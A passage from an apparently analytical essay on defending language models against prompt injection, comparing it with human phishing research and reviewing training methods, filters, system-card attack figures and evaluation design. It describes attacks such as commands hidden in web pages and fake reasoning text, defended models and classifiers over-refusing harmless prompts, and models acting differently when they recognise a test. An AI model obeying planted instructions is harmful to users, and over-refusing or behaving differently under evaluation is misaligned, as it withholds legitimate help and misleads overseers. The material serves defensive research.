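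P is the probability under the current model and P₀ the probability under the frozen copy. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in the probabilities. At the start of training, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, if training makes the translation 20 times as probable and the answer one twentieth as probable, the expression in square brackets is about 6 and the loss falls to 0.44.

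The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it also falls when both responses become less probable, as long as the wrong one's probability falls by a larger factor. The formula has no term for answering a question when it is the real instruction, so the training set needs other examples to preserve that behavior. This may be why the model Penman trained with SecAlign's objective stopped answering trivia questions even when instructed to.

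The closest human counterpart is embedded phishing training, which has had weak results in workplaces. But employees often close the training page, whereas a model is trained on every example, often more than once. The weak results therefore don't show that people learn less from examples than models do.

### Adding more kinds of conflict

People show less Stroop interference when incongruent trials are common, which suggests giving models more conflicts during training. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, tried adding conflicts between goals, which earlier training sets had left out.

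Chen and colleagues divide a task into goals, which specify what to do, and constraints, which limit how to do it. "Summarise this paper in exactly three bullet points" has one of each. Training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained conflicts between two constraints and between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals, so they made 9,544 examples of this type. In each one, the system message and the user message both ask the model to transform the other. For instance, the system message asks for the user's message inside a pair of XML tags, and the user's message asks for the system message with capital and small letters swapped. The right response puts the user's request between the tags without carrying it out.

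This odd exercise teaches a model to work on a sentence that is plainly an instruction without following it, a skill the translating model lacked. A short program computed the right and the wrong response for every example, and the researchers trained two open models on the pairs with DPO.

They then measured how well each model did its main task with a conflict present, as a share of how well it did without one. On four benchmarks with different tasks, this share rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma 4 12B. Getting worse at conflict-free tasks would also raise the share, but that can't explain much of the rise, since average performance on those tasks changed by only +1.7 points for Qwen and -1.1 for Gemma.

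One test case closely resembles the translated question. The model had to translate a French text into Korean, and the text contained a question about a famous biology experiment. The original Qwen model answered the question in Korean, while the trained one translated it. The training examples were all in English and involved no translation between languages, so the training carried over to a kind of task it hadn't covered. Nobody has found this kind of transfer in the phishing trials.

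The researchers also trained one copy of each model on 6,306 pairs from NVIDIA's collection and another on a broader set, which combined the same pairs with the new ones. The broader set raised the average share by a further 18.0 points for Qwen and 10.5 for Gemma. Phishing research lacks a comparison between training on one trick and training on many, and this experiment comes close to one. But the broader set was also two and a half times as large, so some of the advantage could come from the extra examples. Measuring how much would require sets of equal size.

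The experiment also differs from the one on people, which varies how often conflicts occur. A similar test on models would vary the proportion of conflicts while keeping their kinds and the total number of examples the same. In the model study, every training example was a conflict, and on a few tests the trained models did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of excessive caution and recommend mixing in examples without conflicts.

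### Pausing to reason

Some of the better results with people came from teaching them to pause and think about what a message asks for. A model can do something similar by writing out its reasoning before it acts. The closest match is deliberative alignment, a 2024 method that encourages a model to reason about its developer's rules before answering. Mindfulness training likewise teaches people what to consider during the pause, not just to take longer.

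Extra reasoning clearly helps models with conflicting letters, but its effect on embedded instructions is mixed, as the Qwen3 models' results with stray notes showed. It also doesn't stop every attack. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, 17.8 percent of single attack attempts succeeded. Determining whether reasoning helped or hurt would require the same test with reasoning off.

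Reasoning can even make models more vulnerable, because the imitated reasoning that got models to answer harmful requests also works on agents. Ye and colleagues hid a command on a web page that an agent had to summarise. The usual command worked in 0 to 2 percent of attempts on all but one of the models. When they added text in the style of the model's reasoning, it worked in 56 to 70 percent. Scammers can rush or flatter people by email, but they can't easily make an email pass for the reader's own thoughts.

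The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. An experimenter could test this by giving one model the same task with no reasoning, with free reasoning, and with reasoning of similar length that begins by identifying who wrote each request. If only the last version made the model less likely to follow embedded instructions, the benefit would come from checking the source rather than from reasoning alone.

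### Reminders, markers and filters

Reminders are the easiest method to carry over, since a model can receive nearly the same sentence as a person. Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, combines a reminder with a marker. The software marks untrusted text throughout, for example by putting a special character between words, and the prompt includes a reminder not to follow instructions in text marked this way. Unlike a role tag, which marks only the beginning and end of a message, this marker accompanies every word.

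*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections against agents, includes several defences of this type. One puts the user's task in brackets, tells the model to follow only what is inside them, and repeats the reminder after every tool output or file the agent reads. Another places each output or file between labels that name its source and adds a warning. A third has a model rewrite the text as neutral information. Rewriting may remove a command, but it would be useless when the user wants the text translated or quoted.

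A reminder that works for one model may fail for another. For example, explaining which block held the data helped GPT-4 but not Gemma 7B.

Models may handle repeated warnings better than people do. Employees pay less attention to a warning they see every day, but ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights, so warnings in earlier sessions can't weaken its response to a new one. A model could still respond less to a reminder that appears hundreds of times in one long task.

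Warnings on suspicious emails worked better on people than training did, provided a filter had found the email. The counterpart for models is a separate classifier that blocks suspicious text. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested five such classifiers on harmless prompts. The best classifier flagged 7.4 percent of the prompts and the worst flagged 65.9 percent. A person can overrule a false alarm, but a model can't if the classifier blocks the text outright.

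### What the models learned

A model can resist a planted instruction because it recognises the text as data, or because the instruction looks like attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues point out that the difference matters most for new attacks. A model that recognises the text as data should resist them however they are worded, while a model that only recognises familiar attacks may not.

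Li and colleagues looked for signs of such shortcuts in models trained with StruQ and SecAlign. In their clearest test, they put two harmless questions in one prompt. The table gives the results for questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | Refused first question | Refused second question | Second question correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% | 62.0% |
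| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

In training sets for these defences, planted instructions often come late in the input, so a model can do well in training by ignoring whatever comes late. When a prompt contained two questions, these models rarely refused the first. If they had mistaken the whole prompt for a document, they should have ignored both questions, not just the second. With five questions in a prompt, the Mistral model trained with StruQ refused a question more often the later it appeared.

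The evidence for a second shortcut, reacting to words that are common in attacks, is weaker. Li and colleagues write that a single such word can raise false refusals by up to 50 percent. That figure comes from comparing two different sets of harmless prompts. One filter flagged 9.1 percent of the ordinary prompts and 58.5 percent of those with trigger words, but it still flagged 47.7 percent of the second set after the researchers removed the trigger words. Removing them had a larger effect on another filter, which went from flagging 53.9 percent to 23.8 percent. Llama 3 trained with SecAlign refused 18 of the 113 prompts with trigger words, compared with 8 for the undefended model, while Mistral trained with SecAlign refused none.

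Li and colleagues also argue that the defences generalise poorly to new topics, because StruQ lowered Llama 3's average accuracy on three exams from 31.6 to 12.8 percent. But they didn't compare these exams with matched questions on topics from the defence training, so the training may have damaged performance on every topic.

Training on roles can produce shortcuts too. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, in which models trained on fixed pairings of role and task learned to bypass the role. If system messages in the training set always contain one kind of task, a model can rely on the task and ignore the role tag. Position, which gpt-oss-20b associated with the system role, can also serve as a shortcut.

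Like the models, people learn to rely on cues that happen to accompany the right response when training rewards using those cues. In a Stroop task, they learn which ink color usually goes with each word. A course that teaches employees to look for spelling mistakes gives them little help with a well-written scam.

The comparison is limited, because an employee who relies too much on spelling still knows what a manager's request is and would be very unlikely to refuse the second of two questions because it came second. Some of the trained models did refuse the second question for this reason most of the time. Nothing else they had learned about the situation was strong enough to correct their reliance on position.

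Developers can also change what a model practises far more precisely than an employer can for an employee. Li and colleagues suggest adding harmless examples that resemble attacks, as the password tasks in *IH-Challenge* do. Training on those tasks removed wrong refusals on similar tasks but made no difference on TensorTrust, where the model had fewer wrong refusals to begin with. The remedy may therefore itself work best on cases like those the model has practised.

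### Results from system cards

Such shortcuts raise scores on fixed tests, and Ye and colleagues cite evidence from Nasr and colleagues (2025) that human attackers and adaptive attacks succeed nearly 100 percent of the time against models with almost perfect scores on those tests. Readers therefore need to know the test conditions behind the injection figures that companies publish in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's testing. The figures below appeared in reports by The Decoder and VentureBeat and in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

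| Model | Conditions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 0% over 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, reasoning on, no safeguards | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, reasoning on | 7.03% of single attempts, 2.09% with safeguards |
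| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks hidden in material from tools | 3.77% on average |

Most of these rows aren't comparable. Opus 4.8 looks worse at coding than the older Opus 4.6, but VentureBeat describes its attacker as adaptive, and the two tests may have differed in other ways. The clearest sign of progress is in Gray Swan's test, where the attack success rate fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5.

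Of the two GPT-5.6 figures, only the 3.77 percent concerns instruction-data confusion through tools. The 0.05 percent is for users who try to override higher-ranking instructions in their own messages. Both are shares of attempts in OpenAI's tests, so they don't give the probability of a real breach.

Opus 5's record of no failures in 129 scenarios is impressive, but it can't rule out a low failure rate. If the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, a model with a true failure rate of 2.3 percent would still have no failures about one time in 20. Attackers also choose the situation, so it isn't random.

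Any such report should include the number of attempts, because an average over single attempts hides how much harder some cases are to attack than others. For Opus 4.6, the success rate was 17.8 percent for a single attempt and 78.6 percent after 200. If attempts were independent, the rate would have reached 95 percent after 15 attempts and practically 100 percent after 200, so the cases must have differed greatly in difficulty.

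Both companies have since released newer models, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November. GPT-6's much higher failure rate in He and colleagues' simulated scams also suggests that rates of a few percent on a company's own tests are a poor guide to other settings.

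Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as employees do in a laboratory. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43 percent of its automated behavioural audits, an analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. These weren't injection tests, and cheema objects that the card hardly estimates how much the awareness changes behaviour. But if a model were more careful during tests, any defence would look better than it is.

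### How to judge a claimed improvement

A researcher who wants to know whether a training method has improved a model's judgement could proceed as follows:

1. Train a control model. Start with two copies of one model and give both the same number of examples in the same format, but include conflicts only for one of them. Guo and colleagues compared their trained model with the original, so their result combines the effect of the conflicts with that of additional training.
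2. Leave whole kinds of conflict out of the training. New examples of a familiar kind aren't enough. If the planted instructions in training come at the end of a document and demand an action, test with some at the beginning, some in the middle, and some innocent questions that belong to the text.
3. Place every test instruction among the instructions as well as in the data, as SEP does. Vary position and wording independently of the right answer, so that neither can serve as a shortcut. Then calculate d' and c for both copies, on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of conflict.
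4. Measure what the defence costs in fidelity to the embedded text and in performance on ordinary tasks, compared with the control.
5. Let attackers adapt to each copy separately, with full knowledge of the defence. Report success after one, ten and 100 attempts, with and without outside safeguards, and show how the results differ between scenarios.

If d' rises only on familiar kinds of conflict, the model has probably learned the cues of its training set. If c falls while d' stays the same, the model has only become more cautious. A higher d' on unfamiliar kinds of conflict is evidence of transfer, even if adaptive attackers still get through. In that case, comparing how many attempts they need against each copy shows how much protection the training adds.
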